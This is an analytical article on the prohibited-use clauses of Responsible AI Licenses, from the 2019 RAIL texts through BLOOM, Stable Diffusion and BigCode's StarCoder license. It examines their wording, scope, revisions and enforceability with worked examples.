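# Prohibited Uses in Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), 2019 to 2026

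## What a Responsible AI License is, and what the 2019 texts forbade

A Responsible AI License, or RAIL, lets people use and share a trained model, finished program, source code or dataset but forbids particular uses. For example, a developer who releases face-analysis code under a RAIL lets others copy and alter it if they agree not to use it to guess who is a criminal. Each such promise is called a use restriction or behavioral-use clause. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022), first circulated in 2020, names two grounds on which an owner could sue a user who breaks one, breach of contract and infringement of intellectual property, neither of which ethical guidelines provide.

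The RAIL Initiative, a volunteer group, published the first of these licenses in early 2019. Researchers from Google, Microsoft and IBM founded the group, according to VentureBeat's *RAIL debuts license agreements for the responsible use of AI*. They had met in the Association for Computing Machinery's Future of Computing Academy, which Brent Hecht of Northwestern University co-chaired. Danish Contractor, a co-founder at IBM Research in New Delhi, told VentureBeat that ethical guidelines were "just a promise", with no real way to enforce them. Christopher Hines, a patent lawyer, wrote both 2019 licenses, one for source code and one for end users, after talking with the group for most of a year, and he expected several legal challenges.

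The project grew out of a worry that researchers who publish their code lose control over how it is used. The RAIL Initiative gave the example of a tool that speeds up cancer diagnosis but can also serve a surveillance system. The Open Source Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, which summarizes a panel with Contractor and other co-authors of the paper, also cites the Cambridge Analytica scandal as an inspiration. In that scandal, a political consultancy exploited the data of millions of Facebook users.

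### Names, the pass-on duty and the word "open"

The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines a RAIL as a license that restricts how people use the licensed artifact and requires anyone who passes it on to impose at least the same restrictions. Letters after the name show what the restrictions cover: D for data, A for an application or online service, M for a model, and S for source code. A RAIL-MS, for example, covers a model and its source code. The prefix "Open" means that the artifact is free of charge and that recipients may re-license it, and anything they make from it, on any terms that keep the use restrictions. A license that allows only research use and forbids redistributing modified versions can therefore be a RAIL but not an OpenRAIL.

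The second condition is the pass-on duty. In an example from the RAIL Initiative, a company fine-tunes an OpenRAIL model and sells the result as a chatbot. The tuned model is a derivative of the original, so the company must include the original use restrictions in its own commercial license, and its customers must observe them too. The Initiative compares this to copyleft, the rule in some open-source licenses that modified versions must carry the same license. The comparison holds only for the restrictions, because the company may keep its changes secret, which a copyleft license such as the GNU General Public License (GPL) would not allow for software it distributes.

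Despite the prefix, an OpenRAIL is not an open-source license. The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of that term, and clause 6 of its *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) rules out any limit on using a program in a specific field of endeavor. Its examples are business and genetic research. Insurance pricing and crime prediction are also fields of endeavor, so a license that bars them does not meet the definition. The clause's published rationale concerns only license traps that keep commercial users out, which OpenRAILs do not do, but the clause itself has no exception for well-meant limits. A note on the neighboring clause, about discrimination against persons and groups, bars a license from incorporating even export controls that already bind the user by law. The RAIL Initiative acknowledges that OpenRAILs are not open source and uses "open" to mean the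 freedom to reuse, sell and adapt an artifact outside the forbidden uses.

Version 3 of the GPL does not allow anyone to add restrictions, so nobody can put a RAIL on code received under it, as Contractor and colleagues acknowledge. The permissive Apache 2.0 license does allow new terms on derivative works. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, objects to RAILs on principle. In April 2026 its licensing manager called them nonfree and unethical, in a post quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. The manager argued that use restrictions keep people from using a program for the common good, and that RAILs do not require the things that would give users control, such as the training data and training code.

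### The Source Code License of 12 February 2019

Version 1.0 of the RAIL Initiative's *Responsible AI Source Code License* (2019) grants everyone a free, worldwide copyright license to copy, modify and distribute the code. In exchange, the user agrees that neither the user nor "any third party subject to Your control" will use it for any purpose listed under four headings: Surveillance, Computer Generated Media, Health Care and Criminal. The license defines nine terms, including "Licensor", "Contribution" and "derivative works", but it does not define "detect", "infer", "diagnose" or "human oversight", even though the scope of the list depends on these words.

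The Surveillance heading covers two clauses. The first forbids detecting or inferring any "legally protected class or aspect" of a person under United States federal law. The second forbids detecting or inferring features of a person's identity "such as" name, address, gender, sexual orientation, race, religion, age, location, skin color, political affiliation, employment and health. It does allow developers to infer age and medical conditions "solely for the purpose of improving software/hardware accessibility".

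An app that estimates a user's age through the camera and enlarges its type for older people would seem to fit the accessibility exception. However, the app may not store the estimate unless the licensor gives explicit and time-limited permission. The developer must either have the app estimate age again at each launch or save only the chosen type size, and risk having that count as data about age. If the developer also sells the estimate to an advertiser, the exception no longer applies, because accessibility is no longer the sole purpose. The app may also violate the preceding clause, which covers protected classes and has no exception. Federal law protects workers aged forty and over from age discrimination, so age is at least arguably a protected class. The wording doesn't settle whether the exception covers both clauses, but a court would probably decide that it does, since the drafters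 can hardly have meant to permit the app in one clause and forbid it in the other.

The exception does not protect a program that reads names off scanned forms, because it covers only age and medical conditions. Finding a name in the box marked "name" is, on the ordinary meaning of the words, detecting a person's name, even if the patient wrote it herself and gave the form to a clinic that needs it to find her file. The developer could sensibly argue that the clause appears under the heading "Surveillance" and that copying down a name is not surveillance, but the license does not say that headings limit the clauses beneath them, and the operative words forbid the act whatever its purpose. The clause also covers software that sorts letters by address and, because it applies to location "at any geographical level", a weather app that guesses which country its user is in. *Responsible AI Licenses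 (RAIL)*, a guide by the software company Mend.io, likewise notes that the clause would restrict many prosocial applications along with the antisocial ones.

The single clause on computer-generated media is much tighter. It forbids making synthetic or altered audio and video of people and events that a viewer could not tell from a real recording "without including a caption, watermark, and/or metadata file" that discloses their origin. Because this is a labeling rule, a faked video of a politician taking a bribe complies if a metadata file says that the licensed code produced it, even though few viewers would open the file. A wedding film with a digitally brightened sky may break the rule if the editor adds no label. At the launch, VentureBeat reported the creators' example of a violation, in which somebody converts a camera filter into a tool for deepfakes that deceive people and sow discord.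 The clause covers that case only if the deceiver also leaves off the label. It does not cover machine-written text, including fake news.

Health Care has six clauses, five of them about insurance:

- predicting that a person will file an insurance claim;
- setting a premium, or denying an application or a claim;
- predicting a claim from a person's lifestyle, medical tests, demographic details or online activity;
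- setting a premium or denying an application or claim on the basis of such data;
- denying a claim because of a predicted likelihood of fraud;
- diagnosing a medical condition without human oversight.

The two clauses about lifestyle data are redundant, because the broader clauses before them forbid the same acts with any data. The fraud clause is also redundant, because the license already forbids denying claims. The ban on setting premiums is precise in one respect, because an insurer can easily tell whether a program sets its prices. It clearly covers another of the creators' examples, an insurer that raises premiums based on fitness tracker data. But it is not limited to health insurance or to price increases, so it also forbids using a program to give careful drivers a discount on car insurance. The diagnosis clause is the only one in the group that a user can satisfy by changing procedure,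 in this case by adding human oversight. It does not specify how much oversight is enough, such as whether a human must review each case or can sign off on a batch.

Repetition is worst under the heading Criminal, where eight clauses describe what are at bottom two or three prohibitions.

| Clause | What nobody may use the code to predict | Broader clause that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| i | that any person will commit a crime | none |
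| ii | that a person is a criminal or has committed a crime | none |
| iii | that a person is a criminal, from that person's or another's face | ii |
| iv | that a person has committed a crime, from a face | ii |
| v | that a person will commit a crime, from a face | i |
| vi | "a crime being committed", from evidence, facial and emotion analysis or similar features | i, unless it means a crime in progress |
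| vii | that a person will engage in criminal behavior, from personal data ranging from family history to brain imaging | i |
| viii | that a person is a criminal, from that person's or another user's face | ii and iii |

The duplicate clauses show that the drafters feared software that predicts criminality from a face. They may also weaken the general ban. Courts generally prefer a reading that gives every clause some effect, so a defendant could argue that the separate ban on facial prediction implies a narrower meaning for the general one. Read broadly, though, the general clauses cover many uses that few people would call irresponsible. They cover a bank's card fraud filter, because it estimates the likelihood that someone has committed a crime. An insurer's program that flags suspicious claims for a human investigator escapes the fraud clause under Health Care because it doesn't deny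 claims, but it falls under clause ii here. A researcher who builds a risk score from the code to show that such scores are biased breaks clause i, because the license has no exception for research.

The breadth of the restrictions matters because the penalties do not vary with the harm. Any restricted use entitles the licensor to end the license, disable the software remotely and take possession of every copy "without demand or notice". A clinic whose form reader breaches the license faces the same penalties as a police force whose crime predictor does. The drafting also shows signs of haste. One remedy is a year-long notice on the licensor's website that the license "was violated by the Licensor", where the drafters must have meant the user.

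### Why four domains

The RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* says only that healthcare, justice, media and surveillance were chosen for a first version and that other domains would follow. This explains why the list was short, but not why it included insurance and left out hiring, for instance. The Initiative offered a separate license for each domain as well as a combined one, so that developers could opt in to restrictions only where they feared misuse. It discouraged developers from writing their own clauses, saying that legal experts had to draft them carefully to make them robust. The topics for its November 2020 symposium, *Towards Responsible AI in Surveillance, Media, and Security through Licensing*, extended to employment, education and autonomous weapons.

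### Sample clauses from ethical guidelines

Contractor and colleagues drew on existing documents for new clauses. They took four statements from the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, and rewrote each as a promise by the licensee. One statement is that nobody should develop AI systems to spread "untrustworthy information, lies, or propaganda". In the matching sample clause, the licensee agrees not to use the technology to enable this, and to put countermeasures in place if they find it happening unintentionally. Another clause bans imitating human characteristics in a way that confuses third parties. A third, based on a principle about personal identity, bans imitating or altering someone's likeness or voice "in order to damage his/her reputation". The last requires the licensee to tell end users when the technology affected a decision about them.

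The sample clause shifts the Declaration's duty from the people who build a system to the people who use it. The Declaration condemns imitating a person to damage their reputation or to manipulate others, but the clause covers only damage to reputation.

These clauses differ from the 2019 list, which mostly forbids functions of the software, such as inferring or predicting, regardless of motive or outcome. The reputation clause has intent wording, which forbids a use because of its purpose. The clause on imitating humans has effect wording, which forbids a use because of its result, whatever the user intended. Neither would forbid the clinic's form reader. But somebody must then prove a purpose or a result, and words such as "untrustworthy" leave much to the judge. The same paper criticizes an older software license, for the data format JSON, whose only use restriction is that the software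 "shall be used for Good, not Evil". Most users, it remarks, can convince themselves that they are not doing evil. A ban on "lies or propaganda" has some of the same weakness.

A second, far more concrete set of clauses came from AI FactSheets, documents in which developers record a system's tested limits. The clause for a weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States forbids using it to forecast anywhere else. The clause for an object detector that performs badly in poor light forbids its use in law enforcement, security and surveillance. An image captioner produces captions even for things absent from its training data, so its clause forbids using it to identify objects for visually impaired people, whom a wrong description could endanger. The 2019 license, by contrast, had made its only exception for accessibility. Contractor and colleagues present all of these clauses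 as examples of what a license could contain, without arguing for any particular one. Their model license reuses the 2019 text, including the mistaken "Licensor", but replaces its list of prohibited uses with three of the Montreal clauses and a placeholder for more.

### The End-User License and version 1.1

The other 2019 text, the End-User License, governs customers who run a finished program, while the Source Code License governs programmers who copy and change the code. *Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL)* reports that the two licenses forbid substantially the same uses. The RAIL Initiative classes the End-User License as a RAIL-A, without the "Open" prefix, and recommends adding it to a vendor's existing customer agreement. It classes the Source Code License as an OpenRAIL-S and recommends including a reference to it in every file and preferably every function.

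On 20 November 2022 the Initiative issued version 1.1 of the Source Code License, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *Responsible AI Source Code License* (2022) reproduces. The four headings and all their clauses are unchanged, and none of the symposium's further topics became a clause. Version 1.1 adds a paragraph on the duty to pass the restrictions on. Version 1.0 had required distributors only to enclose a complete copy of the license. Contractor and colleagues thought that this wording, which their model license shares, was enough to carry the restrictions downstream, but it made a company answerable only for third parties under its control, which normally excludes paying customers. Under version 1.1 the company must write the restrictions as an enforceable provision into any agreement covering use or distribution, notify later users of them and require its own users to comply. However, the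 new paragraph applies to "the Work or any Derivative Works", and the license never defines "the Work". Everywhere else it calls the licensed code "the Contribution". The two terms presumably mean the same thing, but a distributor in a dispute would have some reason to argue otherwise.

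## 2022: the thirteen prohibitions for BLOOM and their reuse for other models

The 2019 licenses covered source code and finished programs. According to the RAIL Initiative, the first open license specifically for a trained model was the one for BLOOM, a multilingual language model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). BigScience, an open research project, brought together more than 1,000 volunteers to build BLOOM between May 2021 and July 2022 (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, *Stronger Together*, 2023). BigScience's license for the model, the BigScience RAIL License v1.0 of 19 May 2022, ends with a list of thirteen use restrictions, Attachment A (BigScience, 2022).

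These restrictions apply to the trained model but not to its source code, which BigScience released under Apache 2.0. The paper *BLOOM* (2022) presents this split and the detailed definition of a derivative as distinguishing features of the license. A derivative includes any new model trained on BLOOM's output to perform similarly, so a startup that has BLOOM write a million sample answers and trains a smaller chatbot on them must pass on all thirteen restrictions. A company that only offers BLOOM through a website must do the same, because the license counts hosting as distribution.

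BigScience first considered a non-commercial license but decided to forbid particular uses instead. Jernite, Talat and colleagues explain in *Social Context of LLMs* (2022) that BigScience found commercial use hard to define and often less relevant to the risk of harm than other aspects of a use. The drafters based the prohibitions on BLOOM's model card (a document describing what a model can do and where it fails), participants' opinions, scientific evidence and planned regulation, including Articles 5 and 6 and Annex III of the EU's AI Act. *BLOOM* notes that they also drew on BigScience's ethical charter.

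### Intent wording and effect wording

A licensor would have to prove the user's purpose under some clauses, a result of the use under others, and only the act itself under several.

| Clause | Forbidden use of the model | What the licensor must show |
|---|---|---|
| a | breaking any applicable law | the act |
| b | exploiting or harming minors | purpose |
| c | generating or spreading verifiably false information | purpose of harming others |
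| d | generating or spreading personal data that could harm someone | possible harm |
| e | generating or spreading text without disclosing that a machine wrote it | the act |
| f | defaming, disparaging or otherwise harassing others | the act |
| g | impersonating others | the act |
| h | fully automated decisions | damage to legal rights, or a new or changed obligation |
| i | discriminating or doing harm on the basis of social behavior or personal traits | purpose or effect |
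| j | exploiting the vulnerabilities of a group | purpose of distorting behavior, and actual or likely harm |
| k | discriminating on legally protected grounds | purpose or effect |
| l | giving medical advice and interpreting medical results | the act |
| m | producing information for justice, policing, immigration or asylum | purpose |

Clause (k) prohibits any use of BLOOM "intended to or which has the effect of" discriminating on protected grounds, so an employer can breach the license without intending to or knowing it. For example, an employer might use BLOOM to rank job applications, and women might end up lower on the list because the model marks down career gaps. If the clause covered only intentional discrimination, this employer would not breach it.

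The employer could reply that its ranking is based on career gaps, not "based on" sex as the clause requires. A court would probably reject this argument, because accidental discrimination nearly always works through some other trait, and accepting the argument would leave the words about effect covering very little. But the clause doesn't specify how large a difference between groups counts as discrimination, and it doesn't offer a defense for an employer with a good business reason, as discrimination law often does.

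Clause (c) has the opposite weakness. It forbids spreading verifiably false information only "with the purpose of harming others". Someone who publishes invented miracle cures online to earn advertising money, without caring whether readers get hurt, would not violate it, even if many people stopped taking their medicine. The vaguer sample clause against lies and propaganda that Contractor and colleagues had drafted would have covered this case.

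### Lawbreaking, personal data and undisclosed machine text

Clause (a) prohibits only uses that are already illegal, but it lets the licensor bring its own claim against a user who breaks the law. It applies to all laws alike, so a dissident who uses BLOOM to draft a leaflet criticizing the government breaches the license in a country where such criticism is a crime. Clause (b), on minors, requires intent, so it does not cover a homework helper that gives a child dangerous advice by mistake.

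Clause (d) covers personal information that "can be used to harm an individual", whether or not anybody uses it that way. A stalker can use a home address to harm someone, so even a program that writes customers' addresses on parcel labels seems to fall under it. The drafters presumably had in mind a model that repeats private details from its training data, but they did not limit the clause to private or leaked information.

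Clause (e) covers text, whereas the labeling rule in the 2019 list covered only realistic audio and video. It also sets a stricter standard for the label. A metadata file was enough under the 2019 rule, but a BLOOM user must disclose "expressly and intelligibly" that a machine generated the text. The EU's proposal was narrower, requiring labels only for generated images, audio or video that could pass for authentic. Clause (e) applies to generating text as well as disseminating it and has no exception for private text, so a student who has BLOOM write an unlabeled shopping list for personal use arguably breaches it. The clause also leaves open how much a person must rewrite before the text stops being machine-generated.

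Clause (f)'s ban on disparaging others is broader than its ban on defaming them. Truth usually defeats a defamation claim, but a diner can disparage a restaurant by truthfully reporting mice in the kitchen. The clause ends with "or otherwise harass", which suggests that the drafters meant attacks amounting to harassment. On that reading, the diner may use BLOOM to edit the review.

### Automated decisions, medicine and justice

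Clause (h) applies only if a decision is "fully automated", so a company can avoid it by having an employee approve each case, even without looking closely. The clause probably doesn't cover the hiring filter even if no employee is involved, since applicants rarely have a legal right to the job. But it does cover any fully automated decision that creates a binding obligation, even one that benefits the customer, so an online shop whose chatbot grants a refund on its own would be in breach.

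The medical ban is much wider than its predecessor. In 2019 the RAIL Initiative forbade diagnosis only "without human oversight", so a doctor could use the software and check the result. Clause (l) bars medical advice and the interpretation of medical results even with a doctor's oversight. A hospital that has BLOOM translate a patient's discharge instructions, with a bilingual nurse checking every line, is arguably using the model to provide medical advice. The ban makes more sense as a judgment about BLOOM than about medicine. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a post announcing the later general version, says the restrictions cover uses that could cause harm because of either the user's intent or the model's technical limits. A language model that invents facts is a poor source of medical advice even when the user means well. But a ban based on a model's limits becomes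 out of date as models improve, and clause (l) has no exception for a model that passes a medical test. In its FAQ, the RAIL Initiative advises that a user who has fixed the problem must ask the licensor for a separate license.

Clause (m) replaces the eight crime clauses of 2019. It forbids generating or spreading information for use in the administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes, and predicting that someone will commit fraud or another crime is now only an example. Read literally, the clause forbids a legal aid charity from using the model to translate a refugee's testimony for an asylum hearing, and a defense lawyer from using it to summarize a case file. The charity could reasonably argue that the clause covers only uses like its examples, which include profiling people from their texts and "indiscriminate and arbitrarily-targeted use". But the clause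 introduces its examples with "such as", which normally doesn't limit a rule to the examples given.

The new clause is narrower than the old ones, which forbade anyone to predict crime for any reason. Clause (m) does not apply to a bank that uses a model to block suspicious card payments for its own protection, unless the bank sends its findings to the police, because the clause covers only information produced for law enforcement. The final AI Act's list of high-risk systems, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes tools for assessing the risk that a person will offend, as well as tools for migration and asylum. The Act lets authorities use such systems under safeguards, where other law permits them. BigScience named Annex III, the source of that list, among its influences, but forbade the uses outright.

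The BLOOM license drops the five insurance clauses of 2019 and the two on detecting or inferring personal traits. An insurer may now use BLOOM to calculate a careful driver's discount if a person makes the final decision. Raising premiums because of fitness tracker data still risks breaching clause (i), which covers harm based on behavior or personal traits. Inferring a person's religion from their messages is no longer a breach in itself, but rejecting their rental application because of their religion is.

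### Phrases from the EU's draft AI Act

Two of the clauses come almost directly from Article 5 of the European Commission's 2021 AI Act proposal, which listed practices that the EU would ban. *AI Act proposal* (Gross, 2021), a Commission official's slide presentation to national delegates, quotes the draft text.

| Subject | Article 5 of the proposal | BLOOM license |
|---|---|---|
| Whose vulnerabilities (clause j) | "due to their age, physical or mental disability" | "based on their age, social, physical or mental characteristics" |
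| Aim (clause j) | "to materially distort the behaviour of a person" | "to materially distort the behavior of a person" |
| Basis of bad treatment (clause i) | "social behaviour or known or predicted personal or personality characteristics" | the same words, after "online or offline" |
| Who must comply (clause i) | "public authorities", or others "on their behalf" | every user |

The restrictions share too many phrases with Article 5 of the AI Act for the overlap to be a coincidence, and Jernite and colleagues name the article among the sources. The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI also cites the AI Act as a basis for the restrictions, in its entry *BigScience BLOOM Responsible AI License (RAIL) 1.0*.

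BigScience widened both rules when it copied them. The draft Act protected people whose vulnerability came from age or disability, while clause (j) adds "social" characteristics. The clause would therefore cover a payday lender who uses BLOOM to write messages pressing people in debt to borrow more, if the lender aims to distort their behavior and the likely harm is physical or psychological. Financial loss alone is not enough, but the lender need not intend any harm. Gross interpreted the same words in the proposal as also covering commercial motives, and gave the example of gambling-like rewards in children's apps.

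The change to the rule on social behavior matters more. Article 5 dealt with "social scoring", in which a public authority rates people's trustworthiness over time and then treats them badly. It applied only if the data came from an unrelated context or the treatment was unjustified or disproportionate. Gross described the prohibitions as deliberately narrow. BigScience kept the description of the data but dropped the limits around it, so clause (i) forbids any use that has the effect of harming people because of their social behavior. For example, an online forum might use BLOOM to find and suspend members who threaten others. Suspension harms those members because of their online behavior. The draft Act would not have prohibited a private forum from imposing a proportionate penalty, but under clause (i) the forum must argue that a deserved suspension is not "harming", which the license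 does not define.

### An objection to the disclosure clause, and the August revision

BigScience invited comments on the license in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a public discussion opened by the user yjernite. A researcher with the username murawaki objected to clause (e) on behalf of linguistic steganography, a field whose methods hide a secret message inside ordinary-looking text so that a censor doesn't notice it. Recent systems use a language model to produce natural variations of a sentence and encode the message in the choice among them. A label saying that a machine wrote the text would defeat the purpose. The researcher granted that existing systems were only demonstrations, but thought they could become effective tools against censorship, and feared for the field if the clause came into wide use. BigScience thanked the researcher and promised to discuss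 the point with other members, but the thread contains no decision.

The comment cites a paper from November 2022, so it cannot have prompted the new wording of clause (e), which BigScience (2022) published on 18 August. The new wording appears in the BigScience OpenRAIL-M, which adapts the BLOOM license for any machine-learning model. The RAIL Initiative said this license had "no critical modifications" and mentioned only the added phrase "information and/or content", which makes clear that the restrictions cover images as well as text. BigScience edited clauses (c), (e) and (g) of Attachment A. The edit to (c) only inserts that phrase, but the edits to (e) and (g) change what users may do.

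- Clause (e) now applies to someone who generates or spreads content and also places it "in any context" without disclosure. The student's shopping list is probably safe, and so are steganography experiments that stay in the laboratory. A hidden message that someone actually sends past a censor is still a breach. The examples now include images and code, so a programmer who puts a generated function into a product must disclose it.
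- Clause (g) had forbidden impersonating others and now forbids it only "without their consent", with deepfakes as an example. An executive may therefore let an assistant use a model to write messages in her name. The consent that counts is hers and not that of the people who receive the messages, although clause (e) still entitles them to a disclosure.

BLOOM itself remained under the May text after the revision. The RAIL Initiative says in the announcement that anyone with a harmless use that the list forbids may ask the licensor for permission. But BLOOM's license names the licensor as "the participants of BigScience", a group of more than a thousand volunteers whose project ended in July 2022. The Initiative's FAQ assigns decisions about the license to BigScience's working groups on legal and ethical questions and on model governance.

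### Stable Diffusion drops two clauses

*CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) appeared four days after the general version. It is the license for Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. The license's copyright notice names Robin Rombach, Patrick Esser and contributors. The eleven restrictions in its Attachment A repeat clauses (a) to (d), (f) and (h) to (m) of the August text word for word, including the phrase "information and/or content" in clause (c). It omits clause (e), on disclosing machine-generated content, and clause (g), on impersonation.

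The RAIL Initiative confirms both deletions in its FAQ but gives no reason beyond noting that the license "was designed with text-to-image models in mind". Clause (e) may have been dropped because the new preamble presents the model as a tool for artists, and an illustrator would not want to put a notice on every picture. The deletion of clause (g) is harder to understand, because BigScience had just added deepfakes to that clause as its example of impersonation, and an image generator is far better suited to making them than BLOOM is.

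The license still prohibits some deepfakes. A fake nude of a classmate, made to humiliate her, falls under clause (f) as harassment, and often under clause (a) as a crime. A fabricated photograph of a candidate taking a bribe breaches clause (c) if its maker wants to harm the candidate. But someone who makes the same picture as a joke, posts it without a label and watches it spread as news has a good defense, because clause (c) depends on purpose. The license for a widely available image generator was therefore weaker on undisclosed fakes than the RAIL Initiative's 2019 license, which would have required a label on a picture that realistic.

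Some of the clauses that stayed do not suit an image model. Clause (m) still gives "text profiling" and drawing causal links between "assertions made in documents" as examples of forbidden police work, although Stable Diffusion does neither. But a police artist who uses the model to draw a suspect from a witness's description breaches the clause, because the drawing is information produced for law enforcement.

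The *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022), dated 24 November, keeps the same eleven restrictions. The difference is that it no longer requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model or lets the licensor update the model remotely. The licensor may still cut off a user who breaks the restrictions. The RAIL Initiative explains that BigScience had meant the update requirement for emergencies, in which a new version repairs a dangerous failure. Some users feared that they would have to pay for every update, even one that made the model worse, and BigCode, a project for code-writing models, also planned to drop the requirement.

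## 2022 to 2023: the code-model rewrite and the charge of vagueness

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the software company ServiceNow organized BigCode to develop a language model for writing computer code, according to the OECD's *BigCode OpenRAIL-M License Agreement*. BigCode rewrote BigScience's list of prohibited uses twice. The interim text, BigCode's *CodeML Open RAIL-M v0.1 License* (2022), is dated 22 December. The final text, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigCode Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement*, followed in May 2023 with StarCoder, a 15.5-billion-parameter model. Danish Contractor of the RAIL Initiative was among the license's thirteen authors. According to *StarCoder* (2023), the paper about the model, the restrictions are meant to keep modified versions and applications in line with BigCode's principles of responsible AI.

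The interim text changed little. BigCode's question-and-answer page, *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, lists four differences from BigScience's August license. Only one is a new prohibition, on generating or spreading malware. The page does not mention that BigCode also narrowed the labeling rule for machine-generated content, which BigScience had applied in any context, to any "public context". This partly meets the steganography researcher's objection, because a dissident may now email a friend an unlabeled text with a hidden message but still may not post one on a public forum.

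BigCode went much further in version 1, changing the substance of nine of the fourteen clauses, nearly always to narrow them. But in the FAQ for that version, it named only one change to Attachment A, the malware ban, and gave no reason for the others.

| Subject | BLOOM license, May 2022 | BigCode v1, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | not on the list | generating or spreading it |
| Personal data | data that could harm someone | only "with the purpose of Harming others" |
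| Disparagement and harassment | any | only if intentional |
| Impersonation | any | only "for purposes of deception" |
| Discrimination | intended or not | only if intended |
| Fully automated decisions | those that damage legal rights or create an obligation | the same, with an exception for disclosure |
| Medical advice and results | all | only as a substitute for professional care |
| Justice, policing, immigration, asylum | producing information for them | only fully automated decisions |

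### Intent in place of effect

Under version 1, an employer whose hiring filter ranks women lower because of career gaps no longer breaches the discrimination clause, unless the employer intended to disadvantage women. But where employment law forbids unintentional discrimination, the employer still breaches clause (a), which bans breaking any law. The change therefore matters most where the law does not cover unintentional discrimination.

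The personal-data clause no longer covers parcel labels. It also doesn't cover a website that sells home addresses to anyone who pays, even if the owner knows some buyers are stalkers, because the owner's purpose is to make money. The sales would breach the license only under clause (a), if they broke a privacy law.

A less obvious change was to the impersonation clause. BigScience's August text allowed impersonation if the person imitated consented, whereas under version 1 only the user's intent to deceive matters. A comedian may now imitate a politician without permission if it is plainly a joke. An executive who has an assistant generate personal letters in her name, so that customers believe she wrote them, may be in breach even though the idea was hers.

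The ban on malware is simple to apply except in security testing. A tester hired by a bank to attack its own systems, for example, might have StarCoder write sample ransomware. In its FAQ, BigCode interprets "malware" as already including an intent to harm, citing the definition from NIST, the US standards agency, so the tester would presumably be safe. However, the license itself does not define malware and has no exception for security research.

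The rewrite benefited police forces most. A legal aid charity may now translate a refugee's testimony, and a defense lawyer may summarize a case file, but a police force may also use the model to score how likely people are to commit a crime. The 2019 drafters had forbidden crime prediction in eight overlapping clauses. Version 1 forbids it only if the model makes the decision instead of an officer, or if the police break a law or intend to discriminate against people or harm them because of their behavior or traits.

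### The medical clause at work

The StarCoder license includes a rule about medicine and other clauses with no direct link to code. BigCode explains in its FAQ that it kept them because others could retrain the model for general tasks. The clauses also matter because users promise not to break the restrictions with the model's output, which for StarCoder is usually a program.

Suppose a hospital programmer has StarCoder write a program that reads blood tests and flags dangerous potassium levels. The interim license kept BLOOM's flat ban on interpreting medical results, so running the program is a breach even if a doctor checks every flag. Version 1 forbids only advice or interpretation "intended to be a substitute for professional medical advice, diagnosis, or treatment", so the hospital may run the program to help its doctors.

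If the hospital later sends normal results to patients without a doctor looking at them, the program has taken over a professional's job. That is probably a breach, even if the program makes fewer mistakes than the doctors did, because Version 1 has no exception for measured accuracy.

An app for patients is a harder case. Its small print might say it is no substitute for a doctor while its advertising promises that users can skip the waiting room. The clause does not specify whose intention counts or how to establish it. The developer would point to the small print, but a court would probably give more weight to the advertising. If the warning is sincere and a user who runs the model on her own computer ignores it, she may be the one in breach, since she intends the model's answer to replace a visit to the doctor.

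The words about a substitute could also be read as applying only to interpreting results, which would leave the ban on advice as absolute as BLOOM's. This reading is weak, because a substitute for "professional medical advice" most naturally means advice, but BigCode could have ruled it out by splitting the sentence.

The narrower clause is still an improvement. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), computer scientist Peter Henderson and law professor Mark Lemley call blanket bans on AI for medical diagnostics "arguably socially harmful", particularly if they become widespread. Their objection applies to the BLOOM wording, which Stable Diffusion copied, but much less to a rule that lets a doctor use the model.

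### What a disclosure excuses

BigCode also added an exception for disclosure to the clause on fully automated decisions. The clause now covers a decision that "adversely impacts an individual's legal rights or otherwise creates or modifies" an enforceable obligation if the user does not disclose that a machine created or modified the obligation. The online shop whose chatbot grants refunds on its own can now comply by telling customers that a machine grants them.

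It is unclear whether disclosure also excuses using the model to take away a person's rights. A pension fund's program might, for example, wrongly refuse a payment that a retired worker is legally owed. On one reading, the fund complies if it tells her that a machine made the decision, because the exception comes at the end of the clause and applies to everything before it. The word "otherwise" supports this reading, since it treats damage to rights as one way of changing an obligation. On the other reading, disclosure excuses only creating or modifying an obligation, and refusing to pay does neither. The second reading fits the wording of the notice better and makes more sense, because a license meant to protect people's rights would hardly let a fund ignore them just by disclosing that a machine made the decision.

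BigCode's one example does not resolve the question because it concerns a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, and so deals only with obligations. The separate clause on justice, policing, immigration and asylum has no disclosure exception. An immigration office that lets a model approve visas by itself is in breach even if every applicant knows that a machine decided and is happy with the result.

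### Downing's examples

In July 2023 the lawyer Kate Downing published *AI Licensing Can't Balance Open with Responsible*, which Henderson and Lemley cite as an earlier challenge to the enforceability of responsible-use terms. She correctly objected that the license does not define "discriminate" and that its definition of "Harm" is open-ended. The definition in version 1 covers injury to a person's body, mind, finances or reputation, and the list is expressly incomplete, so very few kinds of harm fall outside it.

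The definition is narrower in practice because every clause that contains the defined term also requires a purpose or an intention. A shop that wins customers from a rival causes a financial loss but does not breach the license by doing so. The definition's breadth does cause a problem in clause (j), which forbids uses intended to harm people because of their social behavior. An online marketplace that uses the model to find and ban sellers who abuse their customers intends those sellers to lose business. The marketplace could argue under BLOOM's license that a deserved ban is not "harming". Version 1 makes that argument harder because it defines harm to include financial loss.

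Downing's examples were a reporter, an offender registry and an underwear advertisement, and they do not all work equally well.

The reporter is her best example. Clause (g) forbids using the model to "intentionally defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". A reporter who uses it to write about a mayor taking bribes intends to lower the mayor's standing, even if every word of the story is true, so BigCode's addition of "intentionally" does not help. Like the diner who found mice in the restaurant kitchen, the reporter has to argue that the clause covers only disparagement that amounts to harassment. A court might well agree, but a newspaper's lawyer would have good reason to worry.

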